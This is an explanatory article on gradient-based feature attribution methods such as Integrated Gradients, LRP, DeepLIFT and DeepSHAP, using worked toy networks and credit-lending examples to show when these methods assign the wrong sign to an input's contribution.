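# Do gradient-based feature attributions find the inputs a network uses, and give them the right sign?

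## What does a feature attribution claim about a network?

A feature attribution gives each part of an input, called a feature, a number that describes what it contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. This number is the feature's attribution score. In a photograph the features are usually pixels, in a sentence they are words, and in a loan application they are table columns such as income or age. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) reduce the user's question to "which features mattered, and by how much?"

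Training produces a neural network's rules as a very large set of numbers, and a person reading them learns almost nothing about why the network classified a particular photograph as a cat. Gradient-based attribution methods, such as Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM, calculate their scores from the network's own arithmetic.

### From pixels to a probability

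A network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and rabbits might receive a photograph of a cat. A computer stores each pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue, so a picture of 100 by 100 pixels enters the network as 30,000 numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies its inputs by weights, which are numbers set by training, and adds up the products and a constant. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, commonly the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and so on. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes most current feed-forward networks as alternating weighted sums and nonlinear functions.

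The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Suppose the logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for rabbit. Softmax then raises the number *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

An attribution explains one of these outputs, and the choice matters because softmax makes each class's probability depend on the logits of all classes. If the dog logit rose from 1 to 2, the probability of cat would drop from 0.67 to 0.47 even though the cat logit had not changed. A class's probability can also rise only because other classes' logits fall, which is why *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used logits.

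The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If the gradient of the cat logit with respect to one pixel's red value is 0.02, raising that value by one unit raises the logit by about 0.02. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient for every input number in a single backward pass through the layers.

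A gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in the current input, which is not quite what people mean by an input's contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, illustrates the difference with a one-line network, 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a method that relies on the gradient alone attributes nothing to x, even though setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

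Comparing with x = 0 fixes the example. An input used in this way to represent "feature absent" is called a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that people also assign blame by imagining the outcome without the cause. For object recognition, they propose a black image as the baseline. Sarpong and Commey list other common choices, such as the average input, a blurred copy of the picture or a sample from the training data. None of these is neutral. With a black baseline, for example, Integrated Gradients gives a black pixel a score of zero even if the network relies on it heavily, because the pixel is the same as the baseline.

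### Location, sign and magnitude

Together, the scores for one input form an attribution map. For images, software usually draws it as a heatmap over the picture. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses red for areas that raise the probability of a class and blue for areas that lower it.

Someone who reports an attribution score of +0.8 for an applicant's income makes three claims: that the income affected the network's output (location), that it pushed the output up (sign), and that it did so by 0.8 in the output's units (magnitude). A method can be right about location and wrong about sign, or right about both and wrong about magnitude.

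A score's magnitude is clearest in meaning when the method satisfies completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the network's output on the input and its output on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit features. Its output is a sum of money, so a user can reasonably expect the parts to add up to the whole.

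Not every map carries all three claims. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of the gradient, and for colour images the largest such value across the three channels, so their maps show where the output is sensitive and how strongly, but not the sign of the influence. Wang and colleagues point out that Guided Backpropagation, a later variant that discards negative signals during the backward pass, cannot show negative influence. Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from a layer inside the network, is designed to show only positive contributions. DeepSHAP gives signed scores, so its signs can be tested.

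The sign of a score is also meaningful only for a named output and a starting point. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an interview study with experts on European data protection law, used a credit example that shows this. For the output "good credit", one applicant's scores take the model from an average of 0.7 down to 0.32, so they add up to −0.38. A second plot explains "bad credit" using the same facts about the same applicant. Its scores take the model from 0.3 up to 0.68, so they add up to +0.38.

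### When the feature is right and the direction wrong

Suppose a bank's network computes an approval score as a plain sum, so each feature's contribution is unambiguous. Compared with a typical approved applicant, one woman's income adds 0.8 to her score, her debts subtract 1.5 and her short credit history subtracts 0.3. Her score is therefore 1.0 lower, and the bank refuses the loan. If an attribution method reports −0.8 for income, it is right that the network used income and right about the size of the contribution, but wrong about its direction. Any evaluation that ignores signs would count this attribution as fully correct.

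Completeness offers a little protection here. The reported scores would add up to −2.6 instead of −1.0, so someone who checked the sum would notice the error. But if the method also reported +1.3 for credit history, the total would be −1.0 again, and the check would pass with two signs wrong.

The error misleads the applicant, who reads that her income counted against her, looks for a second job and leaves her debts alone. It is also a problem for the lender, because US law requires it to tell her the "principal reasons" for the refusal. According to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. In 2025 the US consumer finance regulator withdrew its earlier guidance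 on how this duty applies to complex algorithms, but the duty remains in force.

The same rules do not oblige a lender to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so it might seem that signs hardly matter for these notices. They do, because the sign decides which factors reach the list. Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and computes each factor's Shapley value, which is the factor's average effect on the output over all orders in which the factors can switch from the reference to the applicant's own values. The output in question is the log-odds of default, and the notice names the factors with the largest contributions towards it. A factor that helped the applicant has a negative contribution and stays off the list. In the example above, a notice with room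 for two reasons should name debts and credit history. Flip the sign of income and the notice names debts and income, which adds a false reason and drops a true one. (Exact Shapley values would get a plain sum right. The risk comes with methods that approximate them.)

Leaving out the direction can mislead people even when every score is correct. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, trained a model on a public credit dataset and explained its decisions for the 23,459 people it turned down, using SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's family of Shapley-based methods. Monthly income was among the highlighted features in 48.1% of the explanations. One of those applicants earned 4,100 a month, and changing income alone could get them approved only if it fell by at least 581. Someone whose letter says only "income" will try to earn more. The model was an ensemble of decision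 trees, not a neural network, and the example concerns the effect of a future change, not what income contributed to the present score. Still, it shows that people readily use common sense to fill in a missing sign, and can be wrong about the model as a result.

### True of the network, or convincing to a person

Researchers call an explanation faithful to the extent that it accurately represents what the model does with a particular input, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) stress in *AttributionLab* that a reasonable-looking attribution map may miss what the network used, while an odd-looking one may show it correctly.

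Wang and colleagues mention a well-known classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An attribution map that highlights the snow is faithful to that model, even though it looks absurd. A map that highlights the animal's muzzle would be false, and more harmful because it looks sensible and would reassure a developer who ought to be worried.

Researchers have nevertheless used plausibility as evidence for these methods. Lundberg and Lee recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, told them how a simple model worked and asked them to divide the credit for its output. In one task, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if the patient had neither. For a patient with both, the cough adds 5 points if counted before the fever and subtracts 3 if counted after it, so the sign of its contribution depends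 on the order. Its Shapley value is the average, +1. The participants' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with DeepLIFT or LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input.

That result deserves some weight because the participants knew the rule they were explaining. It does not carry over to a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, because a person looking at a heatmap knows where the dog is in the picture but not which parts of the picture the network uses.

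The wolf classifier also illustrates two kinds of error. The network is wrong to rely on snow, and an attribution method would be wrong to report that the network relies on the muzzle. Someone who sees only a strange heatmap cannot tell which error has occurred, and so cannot tell whether to retrain the network or replace the attribution method. Likewise, if a map indicates that a high income counted against an applicant, either the network has learned a perverse rule or the method has flipped a sign. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that no empirical test they could think of distinguished errors by the model from errors by the method, or either from artefacts of altering the input. They turned instead to axioms, properties that any acceptable method should have by definition.

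### History and present use

Researchers used gradients to explain individual classifications as early as 2010, but work on deep image networks began in 2013, when Simonyan and colleagues published their saliency maps. That same year, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of an image to see which mattered for the classification. Guided Backpropagation followed in 2014, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which redistributes the output backward through the network layer by layer, in 2015. DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and SHAP all appeared in 2017. SHAP was introduced together with DeepSHAP, a fast approximation for deep networks that builds on DeepLIFT. Researchers then turned to testing these methods. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) randomised a network's weights to see whether the maps changed, and Hooker and colleagues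 (2019) removed high-scoring inputs and retrained the network. By 2022, Krishna and colleagues had compared six methods on four tasks and found, as Sarpong and Commey report, a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues set networks' weights by hand so that they knew the right answer in advance, and found that DeepSHAP located the relevant pixels but had trouble with the direction of their contributions.

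Today, the most formal obligations involving attribution scores are in consumer credit. Cheon and colleagues describe lenders who typically run SHAP or LIME and list the top-scoring features in the letter to the applicant, and Wells Fargo has filed a patent application for its own procedure. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) treats the group of features with the largest Shapley value as the leading candidate reason for a refusal, but warns that a high score for the group "revolving credit" does not show whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit.

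Developers use attributions to find out whether a wrong prediction rests on an accidental feature of the data, and clinicians can use them to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. An unfaithful attribution can mislead these experts, though they may be suspicious of it. Applicants and patients are less likely to see the scores. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) studies language models that turn SHAP values into a written explanation for the person concerned. The prompt supplies the three features with the largest absolute scores and instructs the model to read a positive score as a push towards the adverse outcome. If a score has the wrong sign, the person receives a fluent explanation that contains the error, without the scores needed to check it.

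## How do the main gradient-based methods compute their scores?

Two inputs and one hidden unit are enough to make well-known attribution methods disagree about a sign. Consider the function

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.8x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

at x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 6. The hidden unit computes x₁ − x₂ = 4 and, because 4 is positive, passes it on unchanged. The output is 8 − 4 = 4. At the baseline, where both inputs are 0, the output is 0, so a method that satisfies completeness has 4 points to divide between the two inputs.

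Since x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) always equals the smaller of the two inputs, f equals min(x₁, x₂) − 0.2x₁. This is the profit of a workshop with x₁ frames and x₂ motors that builds each machine from one frame and one motor, earns 1 per machine and pays 0.2 per frame. With 10 frames and 6 motors, it builds 6 machines, pays 2 for the frames and makes a profit of 4. Without any frames the profit would drop to 0, so the frames seem to have helped. But four of them are unused, and with one frame fewer the profit would be 0.2 higher. Attribution methods differ in which of these two effects the score of x₁ reflects.

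### The gradient at one point and along a path

The simplest score is the gradient itself, ∂f/∂xᵢ, at the actual input. Backpropagation starts with 1 at the output and works backward, multiplying by the weight of each connection and the slope of each nonlinear unit. Where several routes lead to the same input, it adds their results. A ReLU has a slope of 1 if its input is positive and 0 if it is negative. In the example, x₁ reaches the output by two routes. The direct route contributes 0.8 and the route through the hidden unit contributes 1 × 1 × (−1) = −1, for a total of −0.2. The only route from x₂ contributes (−1) × 1 × (−1) = 1. The gradient is therefore (−0.2, 1). Another frame would cost 0.2 and go unused, while another motor would allow one more machine.

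Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of the input, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, which gives (−2, 6) here. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) justifies the multiplication with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is far larger for the second investment, but a person who puts 100,000 into the first and 5,000 into the second will get 105,000 from the first and only 50,000 from the second. The paper calls the gradient a local attribution, because it describes the effect of tiny changes to the input, and the product a global one, because it describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), the DeepLIFT paper,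 points out that the baseline of gradient times input is zero even if the user never chose one.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n copies of the input with random noise added:

(1/n) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + εₖ)

Each εₖ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation that the user sets. Averaging over the noisy copies is meant to make the heatmap less speckled. In the example, the noise affects the score only when it moves a copy across the line x₁ = x₂, where the hidden unit switches off. With a standard deviation of 1, this hardly ever happens, and the score for x₁ stays at −0.2. With a standard deviation of 10, it happens in about 39% of the copies, and the average becomes about +0.19. The sign changes at a standard deviation of roughly 3.4.

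Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has travelled:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Shrikumar and colleagues tried 5 and 10 steps on a network that reads handwritten digits and got comparable results. In the workshop example, the path runs through the points (10α, 6α). Since x₁ exceeds x₂ along the path, the hidden unit stays on and the gradient stays at (−0.2, 1), so the scores are again (−2, 6).

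Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores as gradient times input in any ReLU network without additive constants (biases). Shrinking the whole input towards zero shrinks every unit's input by the same factor, so no ReLU switches on or off and the gradient stays constant along the path. With biases, the two methods can differ. For a single unit ReLU(x − 10) at x = 11, the output is 1, but gradient times input gives x a score of 11. The slope is 0 on the first ten elevenths of the path and 1 on the rest, so Integrated Gradients gives x a score of 11 × 1/11 = 1.

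### Passing the output back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output's value and divides it among the units that produced it, then divides their shares in the same way until it reaches the inputs. These shares are called relevance. Write zᵢⱼ for the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer, which is i's activation times the connecting weight, and zⱼ for everything unit j receives, including its bias. The epsilon rule is

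Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In the example, the output unit received +8 directly from x₁ and −4 from the hidden unit, so with a negligible ε its relevance of 4 splits into 8 and −4. The hidden unit in turn received +10 from x₁ and −6 from x₂, which add up to 4. Its relevance of −4 splits into −10 for x₁ and +6 for x₂. Altogether x₁ gets 8 − 10 = −2 and x₂ gets 6. In a network with biases, part of the relevance goes to them, and the inputs' scores need not add up to the output.

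The alpha-beta rule divides positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) × Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

A common setting is α = 1 and β = 0, which passes relevance only through positive contributions. The output's relevance of 4 then goes entirely to the direct connection from x₁, and the scores are (4, 0). With α = 2 and β = 1, the direct connection gets 8 and the hidden unit gets −4. The hidden unit's −4 splits into −8 for x₁ and +4 for x₂, so the scores are (0, 4). The method therefore gives x₁ a score of −2, 4 or 0, depending on the setting.

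### DeepLIFT and the Rescale rule

DeepLIFT runs the network twice, once on the input and once on the baseline, and records how far each unit's activation differs between the two runs. For a unit x and a target t further on, Shrikumar and colleagues define a multiplier, the contribution of x's difference to t's difference, divided by x's difference:

m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

A multiplier works like a slope over a finite distance. Multipliers also obey a chain rule, so the multiplier from an input to the output is the product of the multipliers along each route, summed over all routes. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a nonlinear unit with a single input, such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule sets it to Δy / Δx, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. If Δx is close to zero, software uses the ordinary derivative instead.

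Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate saturation with the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), where DeepLIFT has an advantage over the gradient. The output is 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), where the gradient is zero for both inputs. Removing one input at a time also gives scores of zero, because the other input keeps the output at 1. For DeepLIFT, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 between the baseline and (1, 1), and its output falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is ½. Each feature scores 1 × (−1) × ½ × (−1) = 0.5, and the two scores add up to 1, the change in the network's output.

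In the workshop example, the hidden unit's input and output both rise from 0 to 4, so its multiplier is 1. The multiplier from x₁ to the output is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the multiplier from x₂ is 1. Multiplying these by the input values, 10 and 6, gives scores of −2 for x₁ and 6 for x₂.

Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining logits instead of probabilities. Suppose a sigmoid output (which maps any number to between 0 and 1) has the logit x₁ + x₂, and both inputs have a baseline of zero, which gives a probability of 0.5. When x₁ is 50 and x₂ is 0, the probability is almost 1 and x₁ scores 0.5. When both are 100, the probability is still almost 1, but x₁ scores only 0.25 although it has doubled. For networks with several classes, they also suggest subtracting a feature's average contribution across all classes from its contribution to each logit, since softmax outputs don't change when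 all logits rise equally.

### One backward pass with different slopes

Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP's epsilon rule and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule are both backpropagation with one substitution. The ordinary gradient multiplies the weights and the slopes of the nonlinear units along each route from an input to the output, then sums these products over all routes. The other methods replace those slopes with another quantity and multiply the result by the input or its difference from the baseline. In the table, σ is the nonlinear function, z is what the unit receives for the actual input, and z′ is what it receives for the baseline.

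| Method | Slope at each nonlinear unit | Result multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | σ′(z) | xᵢ |
| LRP, epsilon rule | σ(z) / z | xᵢ |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (σ(z) − σ(z′)) / (z − z′) | xᵢ − x′ᵢ |
| Integrated Gradients | σ′(z), with the whole gradient averaged along the path | xᵢ − x′ᵢ |

For a ReLU, σ(z)/z equals the slope, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative. In networks whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, the epsilon rule therefore gives the same scores as gradient times input, as an earlier DeepLIFT paper, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), showed. If the network also has no biases and the baseline is zero, every z′ is zero and DeepLIFT gives the same scores too. The workshop function meets all these conditions, so getting the same negative score from four methods is no more evidence than getting it from one.

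With other nonlinear functions, the methods give different scores. A sigmoid gives 0.5 at zero, so for z = 0.01 the epsilon rule's ratio σ(z)/z is about 50, while the true slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule gives no meaningful maps for sigmoid networks because a few features receive nearly all the relevance.

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients give the same scores in a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, because a unit's average slope along a straight line is its change in output divided by its change in input. In deeper networks they can differ, because a product of averages generally differs from the average of the products. But Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT is usually a good approximation of Integrated Gradients, and it needs far less computation.

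Multiplication between units is an exception. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂), which outputs 4 at (3, 2) and 0 at a zero baseline. If the backward pass uses the ordinary gradient for the product, DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 4. The scores then sum to 8 instead of 4, which violates completeness. Integrated Gradients gives about 2.67 and 1.33, which sum to 4. LSTM units, used in networks that process sequences, have gates that multiply in this way, and Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT failed on them.

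### Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM

In the backward pass, Guided Backpropagation sets the signal at a ReLU to zero if the unit was off in the forward pass, as the gradient does, and also if the signal arriving from the layer above is negative. In the workshop example, the hidden unit receives a signal of −1 because the output subtracts the unit's value, and the method discards that signal. This leaves (0.8, 0), so the motors get a score of zero even though the workshop cannot build a machine without them.

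Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. A convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of grids, called feature maps, and each shows how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the picture. Grad-CAM usually takes the last such layer. It gives each feature map Aᵏ a weight wₖ, which is the gradient of the class's logit averaged over all positions in that map, and computes the heatmap

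ReLU(Σₖ wₖ Aᵏ)

Grad-CAM then enlarges the result to the size of the picture. Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.3, and at one position their activations are 4 and 10. The weighted sum is 2 − 3 = −1, and the ReLU turns it into 0, so strong evidence against the class looks the same as no evidence. A variant, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies this heatmap by the Guided Backpropagation scores to recover fine detail, so it loses the negative signals that each method discards.

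### Why the Rescale rule loses the cancellation

The hidden unit of the workshop function receives +10 from x₁ and −6 from x₂. The unit's input and output both rise by 4, so the Rescale rule applies a multiplier of 1 to both contributions, as if the ReLU were a straight line. But the +10 alone would have raised the output by 10, while the −6 alone would not have changed it. The −6 matters only because it cancels part of the +10, and the rule doesn't account for this because it uses only the total.

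Shrikumar and colleagues demonstrate the problem using only min(x₁, x₂), which in the workshop is the revenue before the cost of frames. A network can compute it as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For 10 frames and 6 motors, the Rescale rule, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients each give all 6 points to the motors and none to the frames. Because the frames get no credit for the revenue, subtracting their cost of 2 leaves them with a score of −2 for the profit.

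Their remedy is the RevealCancel rule, which keeps the positive part Δz⁺ and the negative part Δz⁻ of a unit's change in input apart. The positive part's effect is the average of what it does before and after the negative part arrives:

Δy⁺ = ½[σ(z′ + Δz⁺) − σ(z′)] + ½[σ(z′ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − σ(z′ + Δz⁻)]

The formula for Δy⁻ is the same with the two parts exchanged. In the example, the +10 raises the hidden unit's output from 0 to 10 if it comes first and from 0 to 4 if it comes second, which averages 7. The −6 does nothing if it comes first and lowers the output from 10 to 4 if it comes second, which averages −3. The network's output subtracts both averages, so x₁ scores 8 − 7 = 1 and x₂ scores −(−3) = 3.

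These are also the exact Shapley values. Starting from (0, 0), adding x₁ first takes f from 0 to −2, and adding x₂ then takes it from −2 to 4. In the other order, adding x₂ leaves f at 0, and adding x₁ then raises it to 4. The average change from adding x₁ is (−2 + 4)/2 = 1, and from adding x₂ it is (6 + 0)/2 = 3. RevealCancel matches these values here because the hidden unit has just one positive and one negative input. With many positive and negative inputs, it would treat all inputs of the same sign as a single group.

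Shrikumar and colleagues also tested the rules on a trained network. They generated DNA sequences and inserted motifs, short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. One of the network's tasks was to recognise sequences containing both motifs, which resembles the minimum function because neither motif is enough on its own. In some sequences with both, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or below, but RevealCancel never did. Shrikumar and colleagues were testing their own method on simulated data, but the result shows that the cancellation problem can arise in a network that wasn't designed to produce it.

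RevealCancel can give scores to small positive and negative inputs that cancel in a unit that never becomes active, even though these inputs may be noise. On the DNA task, the cleanest results came from using the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the last layers. On handwritten digits, however, the test was to turn one digit into another by erasing up to 20% of an image's pixels, chosen by their scores, and replacing RevealCancel with the Rescale rule made the results worse.

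### What completeness and the other axioms leave open

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gradient times input | −2 | 6 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | −2 | 6 | 4 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | −2 | 6 | 4 |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | −2 | 6 | 4 |
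| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel rule | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Exact Shapley value | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Eight of the ten rows satisfy completeness, but among those eight the score of x₁ can be negative, zero or positive. This is possible because completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, not how that sum is divided among the inputs.

Researchers have proposed further axioms. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this axiom whenever a function has levelled off. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any feature the function does not depend on. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that are interchangeable in the function and have equal values in both the input and the baseline. Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of two functions to be the same weighted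 sum of their scores. Implementation invariance, in the wording of Sarpong and Commey, requires that "functionally equivalent models receive identical attributions".

Integrated Gradients and the exact Shapley value with a fixed baseline both satisfy all of these axioms, but they give x₁ different signs. The axioms therefore don't determine the sign of x₁ either.

Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (10, 6), along which there are always more frames than motors, so each additional frame lowers the profit. The Shapley value instead averages over paths that change one input at a time. On one of these paths, the workshop already has its 6 motors when the frames are added. The first 6 frames raise the profit from 0 to 4.8, and the remaining 4 lower it to 4. The Shapley value gives x₁ a positive score because this path includes points with fewer frames than motors, which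 the straight line does not.

### From DeepLIFT to DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP runs DeepLIFT once against each baseline b in a set D, usually a sample of the training data, and averages the scores:

φᵢ = (1/|D|) Σ_b DeepLIFTᵢ(x, b)

The scores add up to the output at x minus the average output over the baselines.

Lundberg and Lee's original 2017 version used one baseline, the average of the inputs. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019) replaced it with a set of baselines, and Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) gave the full justification in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. For a nonlinear model, the output at the average input is generally not the average output. Suppose one workshop has 10 frames and no motors, and another has 10 motors and no frames. Their profits are −2 and 0, which average −1, but a workshop with their average stock, 5 frames and 5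 motors, would make a profit of 4. Using that average as the baseline would compare the business with a profitable one unlike either workshop.

Using a set of baselines can also give credit to features that a single baseline misses. Chen and colleagues explained a network's classifications of pictures of a black plane, a black horse and an ostrich. The dark pixels got little credit when a black image was the only baseline, but much more when the baselines were 1,000 random training images. The choice of set also changes what the prediction is compared with. When they explained a 74-year-old man's predicted risk of death within fifteen years relative to the general population, his age and sex dominated. Relative to other older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less and physical activity mattered more.

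Averaging over baselines does not in itself make the result inexact. Chen and colleagues prove that the Shapley value relative to a set of baselines is exactly the average of the Shapley values relative to each of them. The approximation lies in the single-baseline scores that DeepSHAP averages, and if these share an error, the average keeps it. Here are the scores of x₁ in the workshop function for three baselines:

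| Baseline | Rescale rule | Exact Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −2 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| (0, 4) | 3 | 3 |
| Average of the three | −0.2 | 1.47 |

The third baseline happens to give the right answer because the hidden unit is off there, so the Rescale rule accounts for the switch. More baselines like it would turn the average positive, and fewer would make it more negative. The result depends on which baselines the user draws and also on the input, because the same baseline can be on the opposite side of the switch from one input and on the same side as another.

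As Chen and colleagues describe it, the approximation inside each unit splits the unit's inputs into groups, computes exact Shapley values for the groups, and shares each group's value among its members in proportion to their contributions. The Rescale rule puts all inputs into one group, and RevealCancel uses two, one for each sign. More groups would be more accurate, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with their number. Chaining the layers together adds a second approximation, since Shapley values for separate layers do not generally combine into the Shapley values of the whole network. DeepSHAP is exact if every part of the network is linear.

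Even exact Shapley values depend on what counts as an absent feature. DeepSHAP approximates the version that replaces absent features with the baseline's values, whatever the remaining features are. This can produce combinations that never occur in the data, such as a toddler's height with an adult's weight. The alternative averages over cases that resemble the input in the features still present. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions give the same Shapley values only if the features are independent.

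Expected Gradients applies the same averaging to Integrated Gradients. It repeatedly draws a random baseline x′ from the data and a random position α between 0 and 1, and averages

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

With the three baselines above and enough samples of α, x₁ again gets −0.2, because Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule give the same scores for a network with one hidden layer.

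### What the SHAP and Captum libraries compute

Most users never choose between the two DeepLIFT rules, because the choice is built into their software. SHAP, the Python library that Lundberg started, offers DeepSHAP under the name DeepExplainer. Its documentation recommends 100 baselines for a good estimate of the expected output and 1,000 for a very good one. Using more baselines reduces the sampling error but doesn't change the rule applied inside the network. The documentation doesn't name that rule, but according to a comment in the TensorFlow code of a 2024 copy, SHAP "does not currently use the reveal-cancel rule" for ReLUs.

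Captum, Meta's library for PyTorch networks, documents its choice of rule more explicitly. According to the description in its DeepLIFT code, as of June 2026 it still supports only the Rescale rule, with RevealCancel planned for a later release. Captum's *deep lift shap* documentation gives the same rule for its version of DeepSHAP. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which presents a package for the programming language R, defines both rules. But on an ordinary ReLU network, DeepSHAP uses the Rescale rule whether it is run from Captum or from the SHAP code just quoted.

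Captum's code contains a partial exception that exposes DeepLIFT's lack of implementation invariance. When an operation combines two varying inputs, such as a product or a minimum, the code averages each input's effect over both orders, as the Shapley value does. According to a comment in the code, SHAP's DeepExplainer uses the same split. The split also restores completeness in cases like Ancona and colleagues' product of two ReLUs. If a programmer writes the workshop function as min(x₁, x₂) − 0.2x₁, working through Captum's formula by hand gives each input 3 points for the minimum, and subtracting 2 from x₁'s score for the frames leaves (1, 3). If the programmer instead writes 0.8x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the scores are (−2, 6). The two programs return the same output for every input, yet the sign of x₁'s score depends on which one the programmer wrote.

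The software can also apply a rule to too few operations. Implementations commonly keep a list of the nonlinear operations whose slopes they replace. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a guide from a library for DNA sequence models, warns that the scores will be incorrect if any nonlinear operation is missing from the list. Users can often catch this mistake by checking completeness. SHAP runs this check by default, and Captum returns the discrepancy on request.

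## What does a positive or a negative score mean?

Suppose a model rates how pleasant the weather is with the formula

f = 2x₁ − 3x₂

where x₁ is the temperature in degrees Celsius and x₂ is the wind force. On a day with −1 degrees and wind force 2, the rating is −2 − 6 = −8.

The gradient for temperature is +2, because one more degree would raise the rating by 2. Compared with the baseline (0, 0), a windless day at freezing point, the temperature contributed 2 × (−1 − 0) = −2. Compared with the baseline (−3, 2), a colder day with the same wind, it contributed 2 × (−1 + 3) = +4. All three scores are correct. The +2 is the effect of raising the temperature by one degree, while −2 and +4 are the effects of the actual temperature compared with each baseline.

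The unit of measurement can change the sign of a score. Gradient times input always uses zero as its baseline, and 0 °C is a different temperature from 0 °F. When the temperature is −1 °C and the slope is 2 per degree Celsius, the method gives the temperature a score of −2. In Fahrenheit, the same temperature is 30.2 degrees and the slope is 1.11 per degree, so the score is +33.6, although the model's rating is the same.

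Ancona and colleagues drew this distinction between local and global attributions. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) call global attributions baseline-oriented in *The Directed Prediction Change*.

Confusing the two can make a correct score look wrong. A common test replaces features with their baseline values, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and the output should fall if the scores are right. In the weather example, replacing −1 degrees with 0 raises the rating by 2, so the test counts the gradient's +2 as a mistake even though it is the exact slope. Iselborn and colleagues ran this test on linear models of credit records and skin images, and the gradient did little better than random scores. Their corrected test accounts for both the sign of the score and the direction in which the feature changes.

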